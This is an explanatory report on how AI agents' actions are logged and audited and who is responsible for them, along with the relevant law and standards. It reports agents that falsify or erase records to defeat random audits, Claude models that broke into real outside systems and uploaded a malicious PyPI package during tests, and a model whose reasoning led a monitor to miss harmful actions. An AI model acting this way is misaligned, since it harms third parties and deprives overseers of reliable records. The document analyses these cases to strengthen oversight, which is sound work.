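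Microsoft marked the report as "reproducing" on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had already changed. On 2 August, the company told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish from 18 August. On a call on 14 August, it said it had no plans to disclose the flaw. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* gives 17 August as the date of the fix. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed the flaw a year earlier.

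Accounts differ on what the log contained. Korman calls it empty, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* says that Copilot's audit event existed but lacked the file's name, and that a test after the fix produced the file's details. Either way, a customer could not tell from the log which file Copilot had read. If the entry existed, a hash chain would have preserved it with the fault, and the sequence numbers would have had no gap.

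Customers also had no second entry to compare with the Copilot entry, because when Copilot reads a file for a user, Microsoft by design logs an interaction with Copilot instead of the usual file-access event.

Korman wanted Microsoft to tell its customers and to issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. Microsoft replied that it assigned these numbers when customers had to take action, and that this fix would reach them automatically. It had also rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman objected that companies use these logs in investigations, in lawsuits and to comply with health privacy law. He has the better argument, because the update corrected future entries but could not fill in the old ones, and a company that doesn't know about the flaw may take a missing file name as proof that nobody opened the file.

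Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes another gap, discovered in August 2025, in the logs of Microsoft's tool for building agents. While studying a phishing technique, the researchers noticed that changes to some agent settings did not produce the expected log entries. To check what was missing, they created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. After 24 hours, they compared the log with the list of events that Microsoft said it recorded. The log omitted four kinds of change, including publishing a new version of an agent and turning off the log of its conversations. An auditor looking for a change to an agent's instructions would need a record of new versions.

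Microsoft had fixed all four by October, but in November Datadog found that two were unreliable again. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem, while Datadog still observed it. Operators therefore need to repeat such tests after vendors change their software.

A successful test is also only limited evidence that the log is complete. If 100 test actions all appear in the log, it could still be missing 3% of such events, since a log with that flaw would pass the test about 5% of the time ($0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$). The result also applies only to the kinds of action tested. The Copilot flaw affected only some requests, so a hundred ordinary ones might all have been logged correctly.

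### Agents that tamper with the evidence

Agents may also alter records. Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence, but argues that operators should treat anything an agent writes as untrusted and protect the systems that record it as critical to security.

More frequent audits do not always solve this problem. Gans and Holden analyse it with a theoretical model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper (October 2026). In the model, an agent chooses whether to break a rule and how much effort to spend hiding it, and the provider audits at random and sets the penalty.

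In a simplified version, the agent gains $g$ from a violation and pays $c$ to conceal it, after which an audit would detect it with probability $d$. If the provider audits a share $a$ of runs and the penalty is $S$, the violation does not pay when $adS \ge g - c$. This has to hold for every way of hiding a violation, so the provider needs

$$a \ge \frac{1}{S} \max \frac{g - c}{d}$$

Take a gain of 10 and a penalty of 1,000, with invented figures for the rest.

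| What the agent does with the record | Cost to the agent | Chance that an audit detects the violation | Share of runs to audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 90% | 1.1% |
| Disguises it | 4 | 10% | 6% |
| Erases it | 8 | 0% | No share is enough |

Auditing more runs can lower the chance of catching a violation. Suppose the agent can disguise the record but cannot erase it. If the provider audits 0.4% of runs, the agent does best by leaving the record alone, and the provider catches 0.36% of violations. If the provider audits 2% of runs, the agent does better by disguising the record, and the provider catches only 0.2% of violations. The violation remains worthwhile for the agent until the provider audits 6% of runs.

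Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it, the agent cannot learn in advance which runs the provider will check, and the provider can make the penalty large enough. They assume the agent knows the odds and compares its options correctly, and that the provider follows its announced plan. Real models may not fit these assumptions. They also note that a nominal penalty may not change what an agent prefers, and that an agent may lose nothing by concealing evidence if it uses the provider's resources to do so.

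Gans and Holden apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents developed ways to falsify a record of computer commands, but the evidence of the main violation survived. They argue that deterrence failed because the agents expected to lose at most the credit for their task, and because OpenAI had fixed the scoring method in advance, which gave the agents a reason to learn about it.

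A second log can make erasing evidence less attractive. Suppose that in half of the audited cases, the auditor can use a payment company's ledger to detect a missing entry, and that the provider penalises the gap as heavily as the violation. Auditing 0.4% of runs would then be enough to deter erasure, and auditing 6% would deter all three options in the table. But the provider would also penalise an agent whose log lost an entry in an ordinary crash.

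## Who is responsible when the instruction came from another agent or company?

An auditor can have complete, unaltered logs from every system involved in a refund and still not know who was responsible for it. Each system records its own part, and often nothing connects its entries to the next system's.

### Four logs of one refund

Suppose the refunds manager started the $60 kettle refund by messaging the orchestrator, and every log from the staff chat to the payment company is accurate.

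| Log | Time | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Staff chat | 08:40 | Refunds manager to orchestrator: "Please clear the small claims this week" |
| Orchestrator | 08:55 | Run 52, call 8: added a temporary exception to a prompt |
| Refund agent | 09:42:16 | Run 417, call 2: requested $60 on order 8821; received payment number 3057 |
| Payment company | 14:42:18 UTC | Payment 3057: $60, requested by the shop's account |

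The payment number links the last two entries, even though the payment company's clock is five hours ahead, but nothing links the others. The orchestrator's entry omits the message it was acting on and the agent whose prompt it changed, and the refund agent's log has no prompt. The auditor could try to match entries by time, but if three managers had written to the orchestrator that morning, the exception might have come from any of them. The payment company cannot help, because it sees only the shop's account and cannot tell whether an agent or an employee asked for the money.

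### Joining the logs

The usual remedy is a run identifier that every system copies into its log. In W3C Trace Context, a common web standard, each request carries a 32-character number for the whole run and a 16-character number for the step that made the request. Each system passes the long number on unchanged and replaces the short one with its own. An auditor can collect every entry with the same long number and use the short numbers to work out which step called which.

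Ordinary tracing works when each step calls the next, so it would have linked the refund agent to the payment tool, but probably not the orchestrator to the refund agent. The orchestrator wrote its line into a template at 08:55, and each refund started later, when a customer opened a chat. Tracing would have given each of the forty conversations a new identifier that didn't match the orchestrator's.

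The shop therefore also needs a record of each hand-off at both ends. A labelled record of the refund agent's input covers the receiving end. At the sending end, the orchestrator would have to log the text it sent, the intended recipient and the message that prompted it. If the hash of the line is the same in both entries, the line arrived unchanged.

A run identifier shows where a request came from, but not what the sender had authority to ask for. A signed delegation can show that, because it states who may act for whom, what they may do and until when, and is signed with the delegating party's secret key. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say that an agent's credentials should be limited in scope and time, and that the agent should not be able to transfer them. They also report growing agreement that agents should stop logging in as if they were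 the user. An agent would instead prove its own identity and its right to act on the user's behalf, so that a log could name both the agent and the user. Research they cite suggests that developers can do this by extending the standards behind "Log in with Google" buttons.

Some agents exist only for a single task and need credentials that last no longer than they do. Others keep running after the session in which someone authorised them. Bengio and colleagues say organisations need a policy on whether these agents' credentials expire, transfer or require new approval. At the shop, the manager's permission for "this week" should end on Friday even if the orchestrator's line stays in the template.

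Every party in a chain can only pass on authority it has. If $A_i$ is the set of actions that party $i$ permits, an action $a$ is authorised only if

$$a \in A_1 \cap A_2 \cap \dots \cap A_n$$

Suppose the manager had signed an exception for claims under $100, the orchestrator had passed it on as "under $200", and the refund agent had permission to pay up to $200. Only claims under $100 would fall within all three limits. If 31 of Monday's 40 refunds were below $100, the manager would have authorised those 31 but not the other nine.

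### Permission and cause

The orchestrator's line might still have caused all forty refunds. An auditor needs signed delegations to judge permission, and labelled inputs and replays to judge cause.

The refund agent's permission to pay up to $200 allowed the smaller refunds but did not cause them. The agent had the same permission the previous Friday, when it was still asking for receipts. The orchestrator's line caused the nine larger refunds, which nobody had authority to approve without a receipt.

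An auditor who checks only whether an action was permitted can also miss a fault. Suppose the manager signed a valid exception that never reached the agent, and the agent skipped the receipts out of a habit from training. The refunds would comply with the policy, but the agent would keep skipping receipts after the exception expired.

A signature also shows only what the signer wrote. If the manager had signed "Please clear the small claims this week", the auditor would know who sent the message but not whether the manager meant to waive receipts. An access credential may provide even less information, since it can show that the agent was allowed to use the refund tool without showing when the shop required proof of purchase.

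### What the latest MCP release records

The rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) affect how easily an auditor can join an operator's log to a tool vendor's. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (30 September 2026), Duraphe credits what was then the latest release, from 28 July, with letting a company use its existing identity system to decide which agents may reach which systems, but criticises the protocol for having no built-in standards for tracing and logging.

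According to the Model Context Protocol project's announcement (2026), every request now carries the name and version of the software that sent it. In the announcement's example, a search request comes from "my-app", version 1.0. This identifies the program, but not the person it acts for or the agent that gave it the task.

The release also removes the session identifier that connected a series of requests to one server. A server that needs to connect them can issue a reference number, which the model includes in later tool calls. This may help auditors, because harnesses often save the arguments of tool calls, while the old identifier was sent in a header outside the model's messages. A server can also respond to a call by asking for more input, such as a user's confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with that input attached. If the payment tool had asked for confirmation that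 a refund needed no receipt, the answer would have been part of the request that moved the money.

MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, a guide to the release candidate, says MCP now has fixed fields for the W3C identifiers, which would let OpenTelemetry tools follow a request from end to end. That only partly answers Duraphe's criticism. A field for the run identifier is useful if both companies fill it in, save it and let an auditor see the matching entries.

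The same release begins to phase out MCP's logging feature, which the Agentic AI Foundation says lets servers send log messages to clients. The AI Alliance lists OpenTelemetry as the replacement, or standard error output for servers that run on the same computer as the client. The old feature will work for at least another year. After that, a vendor's log messages about a refund may stay in the vendor's systems unless the vendor agrees to share them with the shop.

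### A coordinator that other agents cannot see

The refund agent could not tell that an orchestrator had written part of its prompt. Fukui (2026), in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, tested whether hiding a coordinator also changes how agents behave. The experiment had 365 runs, each with five agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some groups had a named leader who shared summaries of the discussion. Others had a hidden coordinator, whose edited summaries reached the workers under the heading "Team policy has been updated", and the rest had neither. About half of the groups also received long ethical instructions.

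In 180 runs, the agents played residents of a building whose automated manager made increasingly coercive demands and finally told them to choose someone to expel into freezing weather. In the other 185, they reviewed a software specification, which contained three planted errors in 125 of those runs. Agents could speak to the group, write to particular members or write a monologue that only the researcher could read.

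Fukui's main measure is a "dissociation index". It combines the share of an agent group's actions that were private monologue and a count of protective words, then subtracts a count of sexual words. Among the groups with ethical instructions, the index averaged 0.65 with a hidden coordinator and -0.34 with a visible leader, a difference of about one standard deviation. The table gives those groups' share of private monologue.

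| Group | Coordinator or leader | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden coordinator | 44% | 11% |
| Visible leader | 22% | 5% |
| No coordinator | none | 6% |

Fukui interprets the 44% as a retreat into private thought by agents that hold hidden power. A simpler explanation is that the hidden coordinator's prompt said the other members could not directly see its statements, which gave it good reason to speak less in public. The comparison of individual roles was also exploratory, meaning Fukui had not registered it in advance.

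The index is hard to interpret because it counts protective words as a sign of dissociation, yet Fukui also treats the lower number of such words under hidden coordinators as a harm. The difference between hidden and visible coordinators grew when Fukui left out the sexual words, so it does not depend on them. But workers in one condition read signed summaries while those in the other read anonymous policy updates, so the effect may not come from visibility alone.

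In the code reviews, every group found at least one planted error, which Fukui takes as evidence that the agents' output hid a change in their internal states. However, the reviews were scored by keyword, and each of the 60 runs with a clean specification also had at least one match. Words related to the two technical errors were several times more common when those errors were present, so the agents were probably finding real faults, but the task was too easy to reveal whether hidden coordination made their work worse. In a small pilot with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, detection fell from 89% to 11% over three rounds, but Fukui reports no comparison of hidden and visible coordinators for that model.

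This is weak evidence about deployed systems. The study used five invented characters in a coercive building, with no tools or customers, which is very different from handling refunds. Fukui also warns against applying the results beyond this model and setting. The results give little reason to think the refund agent would have decided claims better if it had known about the orchestrator.

The check on whether the coordinator stayed hidden is more useful to an auditor. Fukui searched 260 samples of the workers' messages for words such as "orchestrator", "edited" and "hidden" and found 16 matches, all false alarms. An auditor with only the workers' records would have found policy updates without an author. Fukui recommends telling workers and users what an orchestrator is doing, which would help auditors whether or not it changes the agents' behaviour.

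### One intrusion in two sets of records

In 2026, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations in four incidents during tests of their hacking skills. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the environment of its testing partner, Irregular, was open to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

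Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two victim organisations Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything when it first contacted them. One company's logs might have shown someone downloading its users' email addresses, reading their chats and deleting an account. They could not have shown that the intruder was a model that had been given a false description of its surroundings, which was recorded in Anthropic's transcripts.

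The victim's and tester's records would differ most in the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target, realised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented the command from working. It tried to end the task seven more times in a run in which it also broke into a third party's machine. The victim's log would show a persistent intruder but not the repeated attempts to stop, which would appear in the tester's log.

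In July, Anthropic judged that the three incidents it then knew of were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything they found was part of the exercise. By September, it had withdrawn that interpretation, saying that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had since edited the transcripts and re-run the models from particular points to see what changed their behaviour.

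Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had nearly the same name as the fictional target. In re-runs, the model acted against the company's site 69% of the time. Adding a record showing a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). A banner on the site prohibiting access reduced the figure to 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. This model's behaviour depended on whether it appeared to have permission. Since none of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, the tester is more responsible for the attack.

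The false description is a weaker excuse for Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public store of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. In re-runs of the point where the model committed to this plan, stronger evidence that the site was real raised how often the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

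The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run when the reasoning was included and about 50% when it was left out. So an auditor who recovers both the missing instruction and the agent's explanation should still test whether the instruction accounts for what the agent did.

The statement "You have no internet access" was false, but it did not give permission to attack outsiders. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" (Anthropic's August 2026 post gives both versions). Testers must also state the scope in every prompt, confirm before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and check that the task can be solved.

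The misconfiguration and the model's training both contributed to the incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the supply chain for evaluations, because the same partner built all four tests, and Anthropic agrees that none of the incidents would have happened in a sealed environment. But in a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

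Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. It has signed an agreement giving METR, an independent evaluation organisation, access to transcripts and staff for an investigation. Irregular said in July that it was conducting its own investigation. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to make repairs, but it doesn't settle how the two companies should share the blame.

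### Who should answer for the action

The law on such cases is unsettled, partly because many offences depend on what someone knew or intended. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, when the intruder is an autonomous agent. Alston & Bird (2026) note that a person who knowingly did the same would commit a crime, whereas an agent may exceed its scope while pursuing an assigned goal. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks a 1990 British statute may not cover releasing a harmful system recklessly or negligently. Lowenstein Sandler, discussing a separate British government test, suggests breach of a website's terms may be the most immediate claim. A contract claim would avoid much of the argument about what the agent understood.

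Older law on delegation offers a partial model. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), someone who appoints a subagent is responsible to the original principal for what the subagent does. By analogy, the orchestrator would be responsible to the manager for what the refund agent does. But under the *Restatement*, a computer program cannot legally be an agent. It is only an instrument of the person using it, so responsibility has to fall on people and companies. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should hold those who use them to objective standards such as reasonable care. A court would then ask what instructions and checks the shop had put in place.

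The company that wrote the instruction is often best placed to correct it. Anthropic's rules for testers reflect this by requiring the prompt to state the scope. This is a weaker reason to hold the company responsible when it could not have known how someone else would use the text. A payment vendor that accurately says its software needs no receipt should not be responsible for a shop's refund policy. If a model wrote the instruction, the company running that model is responsible for it.

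**The company that runs the orchestrator** sees more of the hand-offs than anyone else, so it makes sense that Bengio and colleagues give it the duty of keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations. That duty does not make it liable for everything the agents do. It can be unclear who has the duty. In OpenAI's multi-agent service, the shop would configure the root agent but could not read the encrypted tasks it delegated, so OpenAI should have at least part of the duty. If two companies' orchestrators gave each other work, neither company would control the whole trail.

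**The company that deployed the agent** is the easiest for an injured customer to find. Bengio and colleagues want closer scrutiny of deployers because deployers control what agents can do in practice. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), after the airline's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Holding the deployer responsible spares customers from having to trace a chain of agents. But it can also make the deployer pay for a fault it had no way to see, such as text that the provider added, unless its contracts give it access to the provider's records and a right to recover the money.

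A company that failed to keep a record should not benefit from its absence. American federal courts can presume that lost electronic evidence was unfavourable to a party that destroyed it on purpose to keep it from the other side. Applying this presumption to every missing log would be harsh on a company whose storage had failed, and the loss of a prompt does not show who wrote it. A milder rule would require the company that controlled the missing record to produce other evidence for its version of events. This rule would not settle whether the company had a legal duty to keep the record.

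Suppose the shop had rented its orchestrator from a software company, and the nine refunds that exceeded the manager's exception averaged $150. With the signed exception and matching records of the hand-off, the shop could show that the orchestrator had changed "under $100" to "under $200", and would have a reasonable case for recovering $1,350. The software company might reply that the shop should not have let an orchestrator edit prompts without review. Without those records, the shop could not show that the line had come from the orchestrator.

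## What do laws and standards require to be recorded, and what may be withheld?

The shop may never have been legally required to keep the records it now needs. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that requires AI systems to keep logs, but its logging rules cover only systems it classes as high-risk, and as of December 2026 those rules do not yet apply.

A refund agent would probably not be high-risk, because the list in the Act's Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, but not ordinary customer service. But suppose the shop also has an agent that screens job applications, which is on the list. The orchestrator adds a line to this agent's system prompt, "Reject anyone with a career gap of more than a year," and the agent rejects 40 applicants. As before, the record contains the applications and the decisions but not the added line.

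### The logging duties in the AI Act

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, or monitor the system in use. The article mentions neither prompts nor messages between agents. It specifies the log's contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

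Both the system's maker and its deployer, the company that uses it, must keep the logs. The Act calls the maker the "provider", meaning whoever develops the system and markets it or uses it under their own name, not the company that serves the underlying model. A shop that built its own screening agent would be both maker and deployer. activeMind.legal's text of *Article 19* requires makers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

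If the agent rejected an applicant on 3 January 2028, the shop could therefore delete the log in July unless the system's purpose required keeping it longer. An applicant who heard about the line in August might find that the log had already been deleted.

Both articles apply only to logs under the company's control, and the shop does not control text that the model's provider adds to a prompt. If a hosted service encrypted the tasks its agents gave each other, the shop could arguably comply by keeping the encrypted entries for six months, even if it could not read them.

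### A delay until December 2027

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The reason for the delay, according to its preamble, was the late preparation of standards and national authorities. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, less than a week before the original deadline.

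If the shop starts using its screening agent before December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) It therefore matters whether a new system prompt counts as a significant design change. A one-line exception for a week probably does not, but a series of such lines could make the agent quite different.

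### Whether an instruction is an event

The best argument that Article 12 covers instructions comes from the purposes it lists, which include identifying risks. For example, an instruction to an agent to reject people with career gaps could harm applicants' rights, since it would affect many parents and people who have been ill. A log that doesn't show when the instruction appeared is not much use for identifying that risk.

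The copy of the law in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* includes the Act's definition of input data as data given to or acquired by a system "on the basis of which the system produces an output". A system prompt fits that definition quite well. But Article 12 uses the term only in its rules for biometric systems, so the definition does not establish that a screening agent's system prompt must be recorded. A company could argue that the legislators would have required input data for other systems if they had wanted it.

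On the more persuasive reading, the Act requires that the log be able to show a change of instructions when the change affects risk, but does not clearly require the text of the instructions. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* advises makers to work out what to record from their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose, because the Act does not list the data. A maker that never considered that an orchestrator might edit prompts could therefore leave the edits out of the log and believe it had complied.

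The phrase "technically allow" creates another gap. A system that uses OpenTelemetry's fields for prompt text is technically able to record instructions, but those fields are off by default. If nobody turns them on, there is no prompt log for the log-keeping duties to apply to. A regulator might well reject this argument, but the Act would be clearer if it required the recording itself.

Official guidance had not settled the matter by spring 2026. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's May draft covered only which systems are high-risk, with guidance on compliance to follow.

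Some researchers read the requirements strictly. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough where people and AI systems work together on high-risk tasks, because many failures come from confusion over roles, delegation and oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An agent whose orchestrator silently edits its prompt would be an example. These are scholars' interpretations and do not bind courts or regulators.

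### Draft standards for logging

Most companies will probably look to technical standards for the detail. If the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the matching legal requirements. The European candidate for logging is prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, published by the European Committee for Standardization (CEN). It has been out for comment since 28 May 2026 and, according to its cover, should not be referred to as a European Standard.

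The draft defines an event as any change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. Both the orchestrator's edit and a check the agent skipped would qualify. The shop would not necessarily have to log them, because under the draft, makers are expected to identify the relevant events by analysing hazards.

An auditor cannot reconstruct a prompt from a log of changes without the text of at least one version. If Monday's entry records only that version 12 of a prompt became version 13, the auditor still needs the text of one of those versions and the exact difference between them.

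Other parts of the draft give auditors stronger arguments. It says traceability under Article 12 means being able to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Anyone checking the screening agent probably could not verify this without at least knowing that its prompt had changed. Where the harm from a hazard is irreversible, the draft requires companies to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. It also defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", so a supplier that promises integrity in this sense is promising that its logs are accurate and complete, not only that they are unedited.

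The European draft refers to a second draft, ISO/IEC 24970, for help, according to VDE, a German engineering and standards association. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes this international draft as setting out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. The description does not mention prompts. By June, the international draft had reached the final stage before publication, but neither standard was finished, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026).

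The most specific text on agents is only a proposal. In *Agent Audit Trail*, Sharif (2026) submitted a logging format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it. The format has twelve mandatory fields, including the agent's identity, the action's type and details, the outcome, and whether the harness wrote the entry before or after the action. For high-risk systems, the draft requires an entry to exist before the agent changes anything outside itself.

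Sharif's format includes the agent's input only as an optional hash. An operator could fill in every mandatory field for the 40 rejections without recording the orchestrator's line, even as a hash. Sharif omits the raw text to keep personal data out of the log. The draft is also an unreliable guide to the law. It gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, although the omnibus had already moved that date. It also says Article 12 requires following recognised standards, but the official text contains no such requirement.

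### The United States and Australia

American work on agents was at an earlier stage in February 2026, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asked for comments on how agents could log their actions and intent verifiably, and on how to link an action to a person's authorisation. These are the right questions to ask about the forty refunds, but the paper set no requirements.

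US federal purchasing rules mention system prompts as one way for vendors to disclose ideological judgments built into their models. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) requires the language models that agencies buy to be free of undisclosed ideological judgments. A vendor may meet the disclosure requirement with its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. The order directs officials to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. The White House budget office's guidance that December set a minimum that included an acceptable use policy and a card describing the model, system or data, but not the prompt. Even if a vendor disclosed its standard prompt, agencies would not get the filled-in version for each call.

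An Australian parliamentary committee tabled its final report on AI on 24 November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Neely's *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (2026) reports that Recommendation 22 covers agents that carry out tasks for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, and calls for laws that can hold that person or company accountable. The recommendation is advice to the government and has no legal force. Such laws would stop a shop from blaming its agent, but the recommendation, as Neely describes it, does not specify what the shop must record.

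Neely argues that companies will need good records anyway if they are held responsible for their agents. In a submission to the committee, one company called for a record of what someone asked an agent to do, what the agent did, and on what basis. That record would include the instruction.

Neely's own example is a product demonstration in which an agent could refund amounts under $25. An $18 refund went through, and software outside the AI model blocked one for $40. That is a good way to enforce a limit, but a record of what such software allowed would not explain the shop's missing receipts.

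| Text | Status | Does it require the instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law, but the logging duties start in December 2027 | Not expressly; a change that affects risk is arguably an event |
| CEN's prEN 18229-1 | Draft, out for comment from May 2026 | A changed prompt fits the definition of an event, but the maker identifies which events to log |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Its stated scope covers events and does not mention prompts |
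| Sharif's logging format | Individual proposal to the IETF | No; only an optional hash of the input |
| NIST's concept paper | Request for comments | No; it sets no requirements |
| US order on federal purchasing | In force from July 2025 | No; a system prompt is one of several acceptable disclosures |
| Australian Recommendation 22 | Advice to the government | No; it concerns who is accountable |

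### Reasons to withhold

Privacy is the most serious reason not to keep the inputs of a refund or screening agent, because they are full of personal data. A customer may mention an illness when explaining a late return, and a job application covers most of a person's working life. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits companies to the personal data they need for a stated purpose and lets them keep it only as long as that purpose requires. If a shop saved every input forever in case of an audit, the practice would be hard to defend, and a single breach of the archive could expose all of the data.

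datenschutz-notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls the six-month minimum a "legal baseline" for companies' schedules of what to keep and delete. The GDPR's right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs to comply with a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. These exceptions can justify keeping records of the disputed runs, but not keeping everything.

Most of the conflict disappears if the harness stores each piece of the input separately. The orchestrator's lines about receipts and career gaps contain no personal data. The shop could keep its instructions for five years and delete customers' messages after six months. An auditor could then see which rule the agent was following, though not how it applied the rule to a particular person. Any instructions that name people ("Refund Ms Ortiz without a receipt") need the shorter retention period or a code in place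 of the name.

Protecting trade secrets is a better reason not to publish prompts than not to record them. A company may have spent months refining a prompt that a competitor could quickly copy. But storing the prompt on the company's own computers doesn't reveal it to competitors, and a confidentiality agreement can cover an auditor. Prompts are also hard to keep secret from determined users, as the text extracted from GPT-5 showed. The case for secrecy is strongest when a prompt contains other valuable information, such as the amounts for which an agent may settle a dispute.

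Publishing a live prompt can also help people abuse the system. If customers had known on Monday that claims under $200 needed no receipt, the shop might have received four hundred such claims. A prompt that lists the signs of fraud is even more sensitive. The risk of abuse usually falls once the instruction has expired, so an operator could reasonably refuse to publish the receipt instruction on Monday and still show it to an auditor that afternoon.

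Cost is a reason to be selective about what is recorded. A run of 50 calls takes up 440 kilobytes, so a million such runs a year would need 440 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Securing that archive, answering requests for access and paying people to review it would probably cost much more. Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that drafts summaries or books meetings, and would ask for more only when an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. That distinction is sensible, but agents that delete files or screen job applicants should also keep more than a chat log.

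Deleting data quickly protects a provider's customers but can leave an auditor with no records. A hospital, for example, has good reason to want its provider to keep no data. But a deployer that must keep records for six months cannot rely on OpenAI, which by default keeps data for 30 days, so it has to save its own copy.

Providers could preserve the text they add to prompts without keeping any customer's data, so privacy is no reason to discard that text. It comes from a limited number of templates that the providers wrote. They could archive those templates with dates and the rules for filling them in, and return a version number with each response.

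### Sealing a prompt with a hash

An operator that will not publish a prompt can still commit itself to the text. It computes a sealed value from the text $m$ and a long random number $r$:

$$c = H(r \parallel m)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function such as SHA-256, and $\parallel$ joins the two values. The shop gives $c$ to someone outside the company on Monday and keeps $m$ and $r$. If a dispute arises, the shop gives $m$ and $r$ to an authorised auditor, who computes the hash again. If the result equals $c$, the text is the one the shop committed to on Monday, and nobody else has to see it.

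The random number stops outsiders from guessing the text behind a hash. Without it, a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could find the ten-digit phone number behind a hash within ten seconds, because there are only ten billion such numbers. Sharif's format includes an optional hash of an action's full content, meant to prove that the content once existed, even if someone has since erased it. If the content was short or predictable, someone could use this hash to recover it by guessing. A random number of 128 bits makes such guessing infeasible, as long as the operator keeps the number secret.

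A deleted text cannot be recovered from its hash. SHA-256 always gives 32 bytes, whether the input was one line or a prompt of 10,000 tokens. If the shop deletes the orchestrator's line and keeps only $c$, the auditor can prove that some text existed but not what it was. If the shop had also kept $r$, the auditor could test a candidate text, such as a copy from another agent's log. The candidate would have to match exactly, because changing a single comma changes the hash completely.

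The seal also does not prove that the model received the text. A dishonest operator could seal a harmless prompt and run a different one. It would be better for the provider to hash the input the model read and return the signed hash with each response. The auditor could then check the operator's copy against a hash the operator did not choose. If the provider added its own text to the input, the auditor would need that text too to reproduce the hash.

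### Redaction, limited access and escrow

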